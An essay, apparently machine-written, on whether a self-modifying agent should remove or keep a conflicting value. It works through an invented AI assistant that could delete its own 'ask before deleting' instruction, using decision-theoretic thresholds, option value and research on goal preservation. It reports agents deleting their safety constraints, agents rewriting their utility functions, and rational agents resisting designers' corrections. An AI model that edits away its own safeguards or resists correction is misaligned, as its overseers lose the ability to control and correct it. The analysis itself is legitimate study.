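# Keeping or Removing a Conflicting Value: The Costs of Each Mistake

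## The choice and the two mistakes

An agent with more than one value will sometimes find that two of them conflict, as honesty can with kindness, or speed with caution. People mostly settle such conflicts case by case and continue to care about both values. An agent that can change its own goals can instead remove one of the two, so that the conflict never comes up again. Here, pruning means changing oneself so that a value no longer exists or no longer has any influence. Honouring means keeping the value and giving it some weight in decisions. Either can be a mistake, and the two mistakes have different consequences.

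Suppose an AI assistant looks after a small company's files. At the start of every session it reads a page of standing instructions, which it has permission to edit. It values finishing tasks quickly, but it is also reluctant to delete anything without asking, and a line on the page tells it to ask. One afternoon somebody wants a full shared drive cleared. Deleting the old folders would take four minutes, but asking first would mean waiting until morning, because the only person who knows what is in them has gone home. The assistant could avoid the wait by deleting the line that tells it to ask.

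An engineer may have written that line after the company lost a year of accounts that nobody had backed up, or a rival may have planted it to make the assistant slow and tiresome to use. The wording would be the same in both cases, so rereading the line will not show who wrote it.

The company is invented, but agents with this kind of power exist. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six language models tools to read, rewrite and test their own system prompts (the standing text a model receives before a user's first message) and let each one decide when to stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports second-hand that, in early experiments, agents able to rewrite their own code deleted their safety constraints to run faster, which is close to the clean-up case.

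### Values, conflicts and self-modification

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) defines values as concepts that an agent considers desirable in themselves. Goals are outcomes that instantiate those values, and strategies are ways of reaching goals, which an agent will typically drop once they stop being useful. Ngo doubts that motivations fit neatly into these categories. The assistant's reluctance, for example, might be something it cares about for its own sake, or a strategy for protecting data whose purpose nobody wrote down. This report therefore uses "value" for anything an agent cares about, including goals and strategies. A hidden function is a useful effect that the agent does not know about. Asking before deleting could have several, such as preventing irreversible loss and leaving a record of who approved what.

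In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz adopts Bernard Williams's distinction between two ways values can conflict. A single act may have some features that count for it and others that count against it, or there may be two acts that an agent ought to perform but cannot perform together. Clearing the drive is a conflict of the first kind, since deletion is both quick and irreversible. Queloz also distinguishes conflicts caused by circumstances from conflicts built into the values themselves, such as the one between truthfulness and kindness. The assistant's conflict seems to be caused by circumstances. If the company bought a backup system, most of the conflict would disappear and the assistant could keep both values. An agent deciding which value to remove can easily overlook this kind of solution.

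*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) sets three conditions for an agent that evolves itself: a signal of better or worse performance guides the changes, the changes last beyond the current session, and the agent decides when and what to change. Deleting the line to save time meets all three, but ignoring it for one afternoon would not count as self-modification. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) identifies the formal ancestor of such systems as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a problem solver that rewrites its own code once a proof shows that the rewrite is an improvement. The assistant has no such proof and is only guessing at why the afternoon was slow.

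### Four outcomes

The assistant either removes the reluctance or keeps it, and the reluctance is either worth having or not.

| | The value is sound | The value is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent removes it** | Wrongful pruning: the assistant wipes folders that nobody can restore | Correct pruning: the pointless delays stop |
| **The agent keeps it and gives it weight** | Correct honouring: some jobs take longer and the accounts survive | Wrongful honouring: the assistant goes on serving the rival's purpose |

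The columns sort values by whether they are worth keeping, not by where they came from. A rival's line could protect the accounts by accident, and an engineer's well-meant line could be useless on a system that backs itself up every hour. A value's origin is evidence of whether it is worth keeping, and it can be strong evidence when somebody planted the value for their own ends, but it does not decide the question alone.

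Wrongful pruning is also harder for an agent to detect than wrongful keeping, because the agent may have lost the value that would have made it notice the mistake. Ngo makes a related point in a later post, *Coalitional agency* (2024), drawing on Nick Bostrom's argument that agents with many different goals will have reason to protect the goals they have. Ngo writes that changing a goal may occasionally be useful, but an agent that has done so will not want to change back. For example, an assistant that no longer minds deleting files has no motive to restore that value, and the mistake may go unnoticed until a ledger is missing.

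Wrongly honouring a value at least leaves it in place for someone to examine, though this advantage shrinks if nobody does. An assistant that organizes all its work around asking permission never learns what would have happened if it hadn't asked, and every routine built around the value makes it harder to remove. How sure an agent should be before removing a value depends on the size of all these harms, which is a question for decision theory.

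### Listening, weighing and obeying

Much of the confusion about honouring a value comes from failing to distinguish listening to it, giving it weight and obeying it. The assistant listens to its reluctance when it considers that the reluctance may be informative and looks for the reason behind it, such as by checking who added the line and when. It gives the reluctance weight when it asks about folders that have no backup but clears temporary files without asking. It obeys when it asks every time, however long the delay. Only giving weight counts as honouring in the sense used here. An agent can listen to a value and then conclude that it deserves no weight, so even a therapy that treats every part of a person as well-meaning need not recommend doing what each part demands.

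People disagree about what it means to give a value weight. Thane, a commenter on Ngo's 2023 post, describes an agent with two values as having two utility functions, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and choosing whatever makes the sum *u*₁ + *u*₂ largest, so that a weight is a number. Ngo rejects this as a model of people who live by moral rules, because those rules often don't settle what to do when they conflict. The value pluralists whom Queloz discusses go further and deny that values can always be measured on a common scale. They still think an agent can have good reasons to put one value first in a given situation. For example, the assistant could reasonably judge that a year of accounts matters more than one evening's delay without having a way to convert one into the other.

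The ways of not acting on a value also need to be distinguished carefully. Removal takes away the value and whatever produces it. Suppression blocks the value's expression but leaves its source active. Suspension keeps the value intact but inactive while the agent examines it. In a language model, removal and suppression are hard to tell apart from outside. The models in Stroganov's experiments began with empty prompts, but each had hidden defaults and safety behaviour from its provider that he could not observe or control. An assistant that deletes its line about asking may have removed the reluctance, or only a sentence describing it.

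John Locke added to his theory of freedom the doctrine that a person can suspend the fulfilment of desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* defends this doctrine against interpreters who think it threatens to make the theory incoherent. Suspending a restraint is harder than suspending a desire, because if the assistant stops acting on its reluctance while it investigates, it will be deleting files in the meantime. It would also have to hold off on the deletions or move the folders somewhere recoverable.

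### Why an agent would prune at all

A conflict between two values is by itself a poor reason to remove either. When two beliefs about geography contradict each other, at least one is false, and we should find out which. Queloz argues that a conflict between values, by contrast, need not be a sign of error, and an agent may keep holding both with undiminished confidence. The reason for removing one has to be something other than the conflict itself, and Ngo's 2023 account offers the most developed suggestion.

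Ngo defines value systematization as the process by which an agent learns to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. He models it on science, where Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, whose adherents start from much the same moral intuitions as everybody else and end up caring mainly about total welfare. In this process, the pressure toward simplicity, which favours fewer and broader values, works against what Ngo calls conservatism, which favours preserving the agent's existing values and goals. On this account, utilitarians accept conclusions that most people find repugnant because simplicity has far outweighed conservatism in shaping their values.

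Simplicity is attractive because an agent with two conflicting rules has no procedure for choosing between them, and a broader value can supply one. But adopting that value may change the older ones beyond recognition. Ngo imagines someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty was only ever a means, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

Ngo also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which values become more specific. An AI that has learned to value acquiring resources, and then trains only in settings where money is the sole resource, may end up valuing just money. The two processes can combine, which can lead to pruning. Suppose an agent has *N* values and folds *N* − 1 of them into one. The remaining value is now disproportionately complex compared with the rest, and discarding it would simplify the whole set considerably.

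Suppose the assistant has six values, each taking one line to state, and one is a reluctance to delete. Removing it would shorten the list by a sixth. Now suppose the other five turn out to be special cases of a single rule about giving people what they asked for with the least delay and expense. The list is then two lines long, and removing the reluctance would shorten it by half, although neither the reluctance nor the accounts it may be protecting have changed.

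Ngo grants that this is very speculative. He is mostly thinking of changes that training makes to a network, though he allows that a model might also reason about which new values would best organise its old ones. One commenter doubted that the account would hold for an AI that suddenly gained the power to modify itself, since it might change its values for idiosyncratic reasons, without the safeguards that human reflection has.

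Thane's deeper objection is that an agent that cares about *X*, *Y* and *Z* has no clear reason to rewrite itself to care about some *W* that sums them up. It could use *W* as a shortcut in calculation and keep checking the results against the things it actually cares about. Ngo answers that capable minds will probably have ways to notice and correct the parts of their thinking that do not make sense. That seems right for some cases. In *Coalitional agency* he describes a medieval believer whose highest goal is getting to heaven and who comes to think that there are no souls and no heaven. He has to drop the goal or adapt it, for instance into avoiding torture while alive. The assistant's reluctance does not depend on a mistaken concept like this, because files exist and some of them cannot be recovered.

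Thane does see one good reason to prune a value, which is to save computation. Suppose an agent has three values, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, where whatever serves *u*₂ always harms the other two, and *u*₂ always counts for less than *u*₁ + *u*₃. Deleting *u*₂ would then save some computation without changing any decision. If *u*₂ would sometimes outweigh the other two, Thane suggests replacing it with a version that is active only in those cases.

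The argument is valid but hard to apply, because the agent has to know that the value will *always* lose. Its record so far can't show this. A reluctance to delete data could be outweighed in a thousand routine clean-ups and still be decisive for the one drive without a backup. Queloz also says that a value that loses comes back as regret, which can lead to an apology or compensation. If he is right, removing a value that never wins could change what the agent does after a decision, even if every decision stayed the same.

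Ease of computation can also favour the wrong values. *The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) models a person as a set of parts with different preferences, a shared picture of the world, and some procedure that turns what the parts want into action. If the parts have limited computing power to divide between working out what they value and predicting the world, those whose values are easy to compute gain a systematic advantage. The paper also gives the example of someone who asks an AI for help with being more productive at work. The AI could do this by making them stop caring about friends, family, sport and art. That would work, at least for a while, and a smart AI might understand that the person never wanted it.

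The urge to tidy up one's values may not be universal either. *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, a reply that takes its title from a line of Ngo's, argues that the urge is partly a habit taught by modern education. It cites Jonathan Haidt's interviews about harmless taboo violations, including a story about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before eating it. Students at the University of Pennsylvania readily gave reasons for their verdicts, and 73 per cent found the act permissible. They were the only one of Haidt's twelve groups in which a majority did. Working-class adults a few blocks away were often baffled that anyone should need a reason. Yet the students were as likely as anyone to say that witnessing such things would bother them, so they had overruled their disgust but still felt it.

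Jan Kulveit raised the same suspicion about Ngo's main example. He wrote in reply to the 2023 post that many self-described hardcore utilitarians look to him more like a somewhat confused verbal part fighting with other parts, which it sometimes suppresses. Another commenter compared a person's stated system to a map, with the real values still hidden, unchanged, in the territory. These are impressions from a comment thread, not measurements, and Ngo could fairly reply that some people do systematize much more than others. But they give reason to treat an agent's claim to have removed a value as rather weak evidence that the value is gone.

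The evidence on the assistant's choice is very uneven. Decision theory can be used to calculate how confident the assistant should be before it deletes the line, once somebody specifies how bad each mistake would be. Philosophical cases test whether removing a desire could be wrong even if nothing went badly afterwards. Laboratory experiments and treatment trials can measure what happens when people suppress a thought, drop a behaviour or accommodate a demand, though none of these is quite a value. Surveys and case reports get closer to what people deeply care about, but are much less able to rule out other explanations. With a language model, researchers can compare the same system before and after they remove a trait. Studies of self-editing agents are closest to the example, but Stroganov, for example, measured the wording of the prompts, which may differ from what the models would do.

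## Decision theory: when removal is worth the risk

The assistant with the shared drive does not know who wrote its line about asking before deleting, but it can calculate how sure it must be before removing the line.

### The threshold

Let *q* be the probability that the value is sound, *L*ₚ the loss from pruning a sound value, and *L*ₕ the loss from honouring an unsound one. Pruning is a mistake with probability *q*, so its expected loss is *q* × *L*ₚ, and honouring is a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected loss is (1 − *q*) × *L*ₕ. The agent should therefore prune when

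*q* × *L*ₚ < (1 − *q*) × *L*ₕ

Adding *q* × *L*ₕ to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two losses gives the threshold:

*q* < *L*ₕ / (*L*ₚ + *L*ₕ)

Each loss is how much worse the mistaken choice is than the correct one would have been in the same circumstances, so correct choices count as zero even though they have downsides. If losing the accounts would do 95 units of harm, and asking every time would have done 5, then *L*ₚ is 90. The choice of unit doesn't matter, because only the ratio between the losses affects the threshold.

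Suppose *L*ₚ is 90 and *L*ₕ is 10, because honouring an unsound line would waste a few evenings. The threshold is then 10/100, or 0.10. An assistant that gives the line a 20 per cent chance of being sound thinks it is probably unsound but should still keep it, because the expected loss is 18 from pruning it and 8 from honouring it.

Now suppose the company has backups, and restoring a folder takes a day or two, so *L*ₚ is only 20. But the delays are driving customers away, and *L*ₕ is 60. The threshold rises to 60/80, or 0.75. An assistant that was 70 per cent sure the line was sound should delete it anyway, because the expected losses are 14 for pruning and 18 for honouring. The formula therefore supports no general presumption for keeping or removing values.

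Doctors face the same problem when they have to decide whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out Pauker and Kassirer's standard medical version. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If an unsound value is the disease and pruning is the treatment, then *B* is *L*ₕ and *H* is *L*ₚ. With *L*ₚ at 90 and *L*ₕ at 10, the assistant would have to be at least 90 per cent sure that the value was unsound, as before.

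### Keeping the option open

The threshold leaves out the option of deciding later. An assistant that keeps the line tonight can still delete it tomorrow, but if it deletes the line tonight, by morning the folders may be gone and the assistant may not want to restore the line.

Economists worked out the value of this difference by studying decisions about land development. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs will often justify restricting it. Claude Henry developed the same idea in a paper that year. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) restates the model in its simplest form. A planner can develop a piece of land in the first period, in the second, or never. Development is irreversible, and by the start of the second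 period the planner will know whether the land is worth more developed or preserved.

Fisher compares this planner with one who replaces the uncertain future benefits with their averages and makes both decisions at the start. If *D* and *P* are the second-period benefits of development and preservation, the planner who leaves the land alone and learns can expect max(*D*, *P*) on average. The other can expect only the larger of the two averages. The difference is the option value:

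E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]) ≥ 0

The option value can never be negative, because the planner who learns could always ignore the information and do the same as the one who doesn't learn. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, as Fisher points out. Someone who cared only about average results would still want to keep the option.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest that a government could clear for farming. If the forest turns out to contain valuable genetic information, waiting and preserving it yields 320, while waiting and clearing it yields 140. If it doesn't, waiting and preserving it yields 60, while waiting and clearing it yields 140. A government that waits can choose the better action in each case, and in the example this beats committing to either action at the start.

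Delaying the decision helps only if the agent learns something in the meantime. The OECD notes that an agent gains nothing by delay if its ignorance cannot be resolved. An assistant that keeps the line for another year without checking who wrote it or what the folders contain has postponed the decision without learning anything that would improve it.

Few studies estimate how large option value is in practice, and their results differ. According to the OECD, a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues found that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. By contrast, in a small survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing at once, without another year to learn more, was over 75 per cent of respondents' average willingness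 to pay. The Costa Rican result suggests that an agent should estimate *L*ₚ and *L*ₕ carefully before considering refinements such as option value.

### A worked example

Suppose the assistant thinks the line is as likely to be sound as not, so *q* is 0.5. Pruning a sound value would mean a loss of 100. Keeping an unsound one means a loss of 5 per period, and the job lasts 20 periods, so *L*ₕ is also 100. Pruning now and honouring forever each have an expected loss of 50, so neither is preferable under the threshold formula.

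The assistant could instead keep asking for one more period while it investigates. If the investigation is certain to find the right answer, the only possible loss is one period of serving an unsound value. That loss is 5 and has a probability of one half, so the expected loss from waiting is 2.5.

A real investigation can be wrong. Suppose it gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether the value is sound or not. The expected cost of waiting then has three parts:

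- One period of honouring a value that may be unsound costs 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.
- The value may be sound and the test wrong, in which case the assistant prunes it by mistake. This costs 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10.
- The value may be unsound and the test wrong, in which case the assistant keeps it for the remaining 19 periods. This costs 0.5 × 0.2 × 95 = 9.5.

The total is 22, less than half the total for deciding at once. Waiting is better even with a fairly poor test, as long as the test is right more than about 51 per cent of the time.

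This is partly because the assistant started out undecided. If it had been 90 per cent sure that the value was sound, an "unsound" result from the same test would have lowered its confidence only to about 69 per cent, still well above the threshold. Neither result could have changed its decision to keep the value, so it would have had no reason to run the test.

Being able to wait also makes immediate pruning harder to justify. If a perfect test will be available next period, the expected loss is 5 × (1 − *q*) from waiting and 100 × *q* from pruning now. Pruning now is better only if *q* is below 5/105, or about 0.05, compared with 0.50 without a test. An assistant that was 80 per cent sure a rival had planted the line should delete it if tonight is its only chance to decide, but should wait if someone who knows the answer will be in tomorrow.

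### Entrenchment as a cost of delay

The value may be harder to remove after the test than before it, though the analysis so far has assumed otherwise. Routines build up around any value, and a planted instruction may also lead the assistant to write further instructions that protect it. Waiting, like removal, can then do irreversible harm, because the value becomes harder to remove the longer the assistant keeps it.

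Suppose an unsound value has a 30 per cent chance of entrenching itself during the one-period wait, after which the assistant can't remove it. This matters when the value is unsound and the test correctly identifies it as unsound, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In 30 per cent of those cases the value is already entrenched, and the assistant bears the remaining loss of 95. This adds 0.4 × 0.3 × 95 = 11.4 to the expected loss, bringing the total to 33.4. Waiting is still better than deciding at once.

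If *e* is the probability of entrenchment, waiting and then following the test has an expected loss of 22 + 38*e*. This reaches 50, the expected loss from pruning now, when *e* is 28/38, or about 74 per cent. Above that level, the assistant does better to prune now.

| What the assistant can do | Expected cost when *q* = 0.5 | Prune now only if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Decide now, with no test | 50 | 0.50 |
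| Wait for a perfect test | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Wait for a test that is right 80% of the time | 22 | 0.23 |
| The same test, with a 30% chance of entrenchment | 33.4 | 0.37 |

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, observes that environmental policy also involves two opposing kinds of irreversibility. A utility that installs scrubbers can't get the money back, which is a reason to wait for better information. But pollution may stay in the atmosphere or a lake for decades, which is a reason to act early. The sunk cost corresponds to removing a value that the agent can't restore, and the lasting pollution to keeping one that it may later be unable to remove.

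Pindyck's model illustrates how much the second kind can matter. In one version, the stock of a pollutant fluctuates unpredictably and a government must decide how high to let it rise before paying to stop emissions. If the pollutant decays by 2 per cent a year, the government should act when the stock reaches about 13 million tons. If it never decays, the threshold is 6.7 million, roughly half as much. Greater uncertainty, by contrast, makes a longer delay worthwhile in all of Pindyck's models. He explains that adopting a policy commits society to all its future costs, whereas waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. He also warns that the result depends on his assumption that none of the policy's costs can be recovered, which may be extreme.

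An agent may also be unable to learn anything by waiting. In the standard model, information arrives with time whatever the agent does. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers cases where only an irreversible commitment produces new information, such as the release of genetically modified organisms, and shows that the argument for waiting can then disappear. The assistant might likewise be able to find out whether it needs its reluctance only by working without it, in which case it would learn nothing from another month of asking permission.

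A reversible trial would often solve this problem. The assistant could drop the line for a week and, instead of deleting folders, move them to a place where anyone can recover them. That protects the folders but may not protect the assistant, since evidence from agents that edit their own instructions suggests that some effects of an edit can remain after it is undone.

### The smoke-detector principle

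The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse has explained why a reluctance can be valuable even if it has never yet prevented a loss. An agent estimating *q* will naturally look at how often a value has been useful, so it can badly misjudge such a reluctance as a nuisance.

In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), Nesse compares bodily defences such as pain, fever, vomiting and panic to smoke detectors that go off when somebody burns the toast. People put up with false alarms because these do little harm, and because a detector that never went off by mistake would miss some fires.

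The reasoning is a special case of the threshold formula. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse imagines an animal that hears a noise behind a bush. Running away uses 300 kilocalories, and an attack by a predator would mean a loss of 300,000 on average. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the probability of a predator exceeds 300/300,000, or one in a thousand. In the formula, *L*ₕ is the 300 kilocalories wasted on a false alarm, and *L*ₚ is the extra 299,700 lost by staying put when the predator is real, since running would have used 300 anyway. The threshold is then 300/(299,700 + 300), which is also one in a thousand.

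Nesse's figure of 999 false alarms in every 1,000 flights at this threshold applies only to noises that barely justify running. Some noises are much more suspicious, so the share of false alarms among all flights is lower. That share depends on how common danger is and how well the cues distinguish it from harmless noise. Signal detection theory accounts for both by treating the intensity of a cue as drawn from one of two overlapping bell curves, one for danger and one for noise, and finding the intensity above which responding is worthwhile.

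Nesse works through several cases:

| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a response | Share of cues that come from real danger | Distance between the two curves, in standard deviations | Share of responses that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4 | 65% |

Making the disaster a hundred times worse raises the share of alarms that are false only from 37 to 50 per cent. The share can't go higher while half of all cues come from real danger, because even an animal that ran from everything would be right half the time. False alarms become the majority only when the danger is rare as well as severe. Better information reduces them, but in Nesse's last case they are still the majority even with very distinct cues.

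The assistant's reluctance fits this pattern closely. Asking takes little effort, losing a year of accounts is a disaster, and folders without a backup are rare. The assistant would therefore ask many unnecessary questions in a row whether its reluctance was sound or useless. Many approvals in a row are some evidence against the reluctance, but much weaker than they seem.

The same reasoning shows that an agent can safely override a sound value most of the time. Nesse, a doctor, writes that life is vastly better now that drugs can usually control defences such as fever and cough. He thinks blocking them is usually safe, either because the alarm is false or because the body has other protection. But suppressing a cough with codeine after surgery can cause pneumonia if the patient needs the cough to clear the lungs. In his contribution to *What's Your Law?* (2004), Nesse states that blocking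 a defence yields a net benefit only if we can anticipate when the response is likely to be essential.

Taking a painkiller for a headache overrides pain only until the drug wears off. Being born without the capacity for pain resembles pruning, because the person has no pain response left when a serious injury occurs. Nesse notes that people born with this condition die in early adulthood.

Suppose the assistant gets 1,000 requests, each to delete a different folder. One folder is irreplaceable, and deleting it counts as a loss of 5,000, while each question counts as a loss of 1. Asking every time means a total loss of 1,000, and removing the reluctance means a loss of 5,000. Now suppose a register lists 900 of the folders as having backups. If the register is accurate, asking only about the other 100 reduces the loss to 100. Overriding the reluctance for the 900 saves 900, so it is worthwhile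 as long as the chance that the irreplaceable folder is among them is below 900/5,000, or 18 per cent. The assistant then does better than if it always asked or never asked, but only because it still has the reluctance for the other 100.

Many values, like fever, also allow a choice of how strongly to respond. Nesse suggests strengthening such a defence until any further increase would do more harm than it prevents. An agent will rarely find exactly the right level, so it matters which error is worse. In an example he plots, the harm done by the defence rises steadily as it gets stronger, while the harm from the threat falls quickly at first and then slowly. The two harms total 0.44 at the best level, about 0.50 three units above it and about 0.75 three units below it. An agent facing harms like these should give a value slightly more weight than its best guess. With fever the advice can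 reverse, because a very high temperature may cause seizures, which makes too strong a response the more dangerous error.

Nesse also describes how one false alarm can make the next more likely. People who have a panic attack tend to react as if they had met a real danger, becoming more cautious and more prone to further attacks. Some avoid leaving the house, so that when they do go out, the slightest cue can set off another attack. In such cases, an agent that treats false alarms as harmless will underestimate *L*ₕ. Nesse warns clinicians against concluding from his theory that defences are always useful.

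### Where the calculation becomes unreliable

The formula's result depends on the numbers put into it, and people are not consistent about those numbers. *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis* reports interviews with 242 physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh about patients who might have tuberculosis although a standard test had found no bacteria. On a ten-point scale, the physicians rated failing to treat a sick patient about three times as bad as treating a healthy one, which implies treating once the probability of disease reaches 25 per cent. Figures from the medical literature implied a threshold of about 6 per cent. The physicians' own estimates of mortality, combined with the regret they said they would feel over an unjustified death, implied 2 per cent.

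These physicians were judging a familiar disease with published death rates. An agent that must guess what an unexplained value is for will presumably do worse, but it can check whether its uncertainty would change the decision. If the assistant thinks that *L*ₚ is between 50 and 200 and *L*ₕ is between 10 and 40, the threshold is between 0.05 and 0.44. An assistant that puts *q* at 0.6 should keep the value whichever figures are right. At 0.2, the decision depends on the figures, and looking for more evidence is probably better than refining the arithmetic.

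An assistant could also count the same worry twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the medical threshold works only if the probability of disease and the losses are independent. It fails when doctors define a disease by the very outcome they are trying to prevent, as with a recurrent blood clot. An assistant thinking about the lost accounts could make this mistake by raising *q* because the line might have prevented such a loss, then raising *L*ₚ for the same reason.

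They take the underlying condition as given and ask how likely the bad outcome would have to be for the decision to change. The assistant could similarly compare the harm its reluctance prevents with the harm it causes, instead of judging whether the reluctance is sound. If asking prevents 80 per cent of data losses but does as much harm as 4 losses a year, it is worth keeping when there would be more than 5 losses a year without it.

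Small concessions also add up. Nesse gives the example of towns that ban parking next to fire hydrants, although the chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a given day is below one in 100,000. He suspects that towns would be safer if they installed parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department. *L*ₕ likewise has to include every future delay, not just one evening's. In the worked example, if the value caused a loss of 5 per period for 200 periods instead of 20, *L*ₕ would be 1,000 and the threshold would rise from 0.50 to 0.91. If the job lasted 20 periods but each concession were 10 per cent larger than the last, *L*ₕ would be about 286 and the threshold 0.74.

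Adding up the costs may not be enough, because concessions can use up something the agent needs to survive. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, object that the standard theory assumes a single decision. They model an animal that uses one unit of energy each period and gains two if it forages. It dies if its reserves run out or if it forages while a predator is present, and it must store ten units before it can reproduce.

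In this model, such an animal should flee less readily when predators are more common, which is the opposite of what the standard theory predicts. Where predators are rare, it can run from a suspicious noise and eat later, but where they are common, running now means facing the same danger later with less energy. This holds only if fleeing uses up reserves and the danger persists. If the danger will soon pass, the animal should hide and wait.

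If every drive in a company might contain something irreplaceable and an assistant stops to ask each time, the company may run out of storage or lose customers. The assistant would then have to accept more risk on each deletion than the simple threshold allows. But if the only problem is that one colleague is away until Monday, it should wait.

Extreme losses cause a different problem. Suppose *L*ₕ is 100 and *L*ₚ is a million. The threshold falls to about 0.0001, and the assistant should keep the value unless it is 99.99 per cent sure that the value is unsound. Nesse calls his analysis a more practical variation on Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God, and his analysis shares some of the Wager's problems. A rival who knew how the assistant made decisions could add a warning to the planted line that any unapproved deletion would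 destroy the company. If the assistant took that warning as its estimate of *L*ₚ, the rival could prevent the removal of a manipulated value just by threatening a large enough disaster. An equally extreme estimate of *L*ₕ would raise the threshold close to 1, and the assistant would delete almost anything that looked suspicious.

One response is to decide without the probability *q*. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* studies an agent that faces total uncertainty and chooses the option with the least bad worst case. The results resemble those of the standard theory, but with important numerical differences. In the worked example, pruning now and honouring forever can each cost 100, while waiting for a perfect test can cost at most 5. With the test that is right 80 per cent of the time, the expected cost of waiting is 20 if the value is sound and 24 if it is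 not. The rule therefore favours waiting with either test, without any estimate of how likely the value is to be sound.

Even without *q*, the calculation still includes the losses, and the agent's estimates of these depend on whether it makes them before or after removing the value.

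## Decision theory: which values judge the change

An agent that removes a value also changes the standard by which it measures the loss. While the assistant is still reluctant to delete things unasked, it might put the loss from wrongful pruning at 90 and the loss from wrongful honouring at 10, as in the earlier example, and keep the line. After deleting the line, it may see the missing accounts as only an afternoon of complaints, a loss of 10. The threshold then rises from 0.10 to 0.50, so if the assistant gives the reluctance a 20 per cent chance of being sound, it concludes that it was right to delete the line.

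### The argument that agents keep their goals

On one view, an agent should judge the change by the values it has when it decides. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions share them.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem and found cases where it fails. At each step, an agent in their model chooses an action and also the utility function it will use next, which scores what happens from 0 to 1. Each step into the future counts for less, by a discount factor *γ*. They compare three kinds of agent:

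| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Does it foresee that an edit will change its later actions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Not in the basic version | It rewrites its utility function so that everything scores 1 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | It is indifferent to edits and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | It makes only edits that are harmless by its present standard |

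Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent uses the bug because it will then get the highest possible total, 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*), whatever happens on the board. The ignorant agent still judges by chess results, but it doesn't foresee that it would stop trying to win, so it sees no difference between making the edit and not making it. The realistic agent foresees this and leaves its utility function alone.

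Everitt and colleagues proved that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The agent may still edit itself, for instance to run faster.

The proof assumes that the agent always picks the best action, knows how each edit would change the agent, and neither likes nor dislikes edits in themselves. It also assumes that the agent's surroundings don't react to the edits. The assistant doesn't meet the assumption about knowledge, because it can't be sure how deleting the line would affect its reluctance.

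Small errors in choice can lead to large losses when an agent can edit itself. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents whose choices can fall short of the best by a small amount *ε*. Because such an agent discounts the future by a factor *γ* at each step, it may accept an edit that does great harm later if the discounted harm is smaller than *ε*. By step *t*, the loss can reach *ε*/*γ*^(*t*−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − *γ*). If *γ* is 0.9 and *ε* is 0.1, the initial error is only 1 per cent of the maximum, but in the worst case the loss reaches the maximum by about step 45. Agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs or utility functions do no worse with the ability to edit themselves than without it.

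Even where the theorem holds, the agent preserves whatever utility function it started with. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. If the rival's line were the assistant's entire utility function, a perfectly rational assistant would keep serving the rival.

### Two values in one agent

The theorem also starts from a single utility function, so it can't settle a conflict between two values. If the function counts only speed, the assistant should delete its reluctance, and if it counts only caution, its wish to be quick. If the function is the sum of the two, the assistant should keep both, or at least keep acting as though it had both. Choosing between these functions means deciding how much each value counts, which is what the conflict is about.

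In Kulveit and Hadshar's toy model, an agent has parts, a shared picture of the world and a rule for turning the parts' preferences into action. "What the agent wants" could mean the output of its present rule, what the individual parts want, or the output of a Pareto-optimal rule, which satisfies one part more whenever that is possible without satisfying another less.

Judging a change by the output of the present rule systematically neglects some parts, because rules such as voting represent preferences imperfectly. Suppose the assistant has five parts and decides by majority. Three gain slightly from finishing tonight, and two lose heavily if the folders are irreplaceable. The vote is 3 to 2 for deletion, however heavy that loss is. Kulveit and Hadshar add that a clever learner could work out the parts and the rule, then win more approval by changing the parts, as in their example of the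 person who wants to be more productive at work. If the assistant removed its two cautious parts, the vote for deletion would be unanimous, but deleting the folders would be just as risky.

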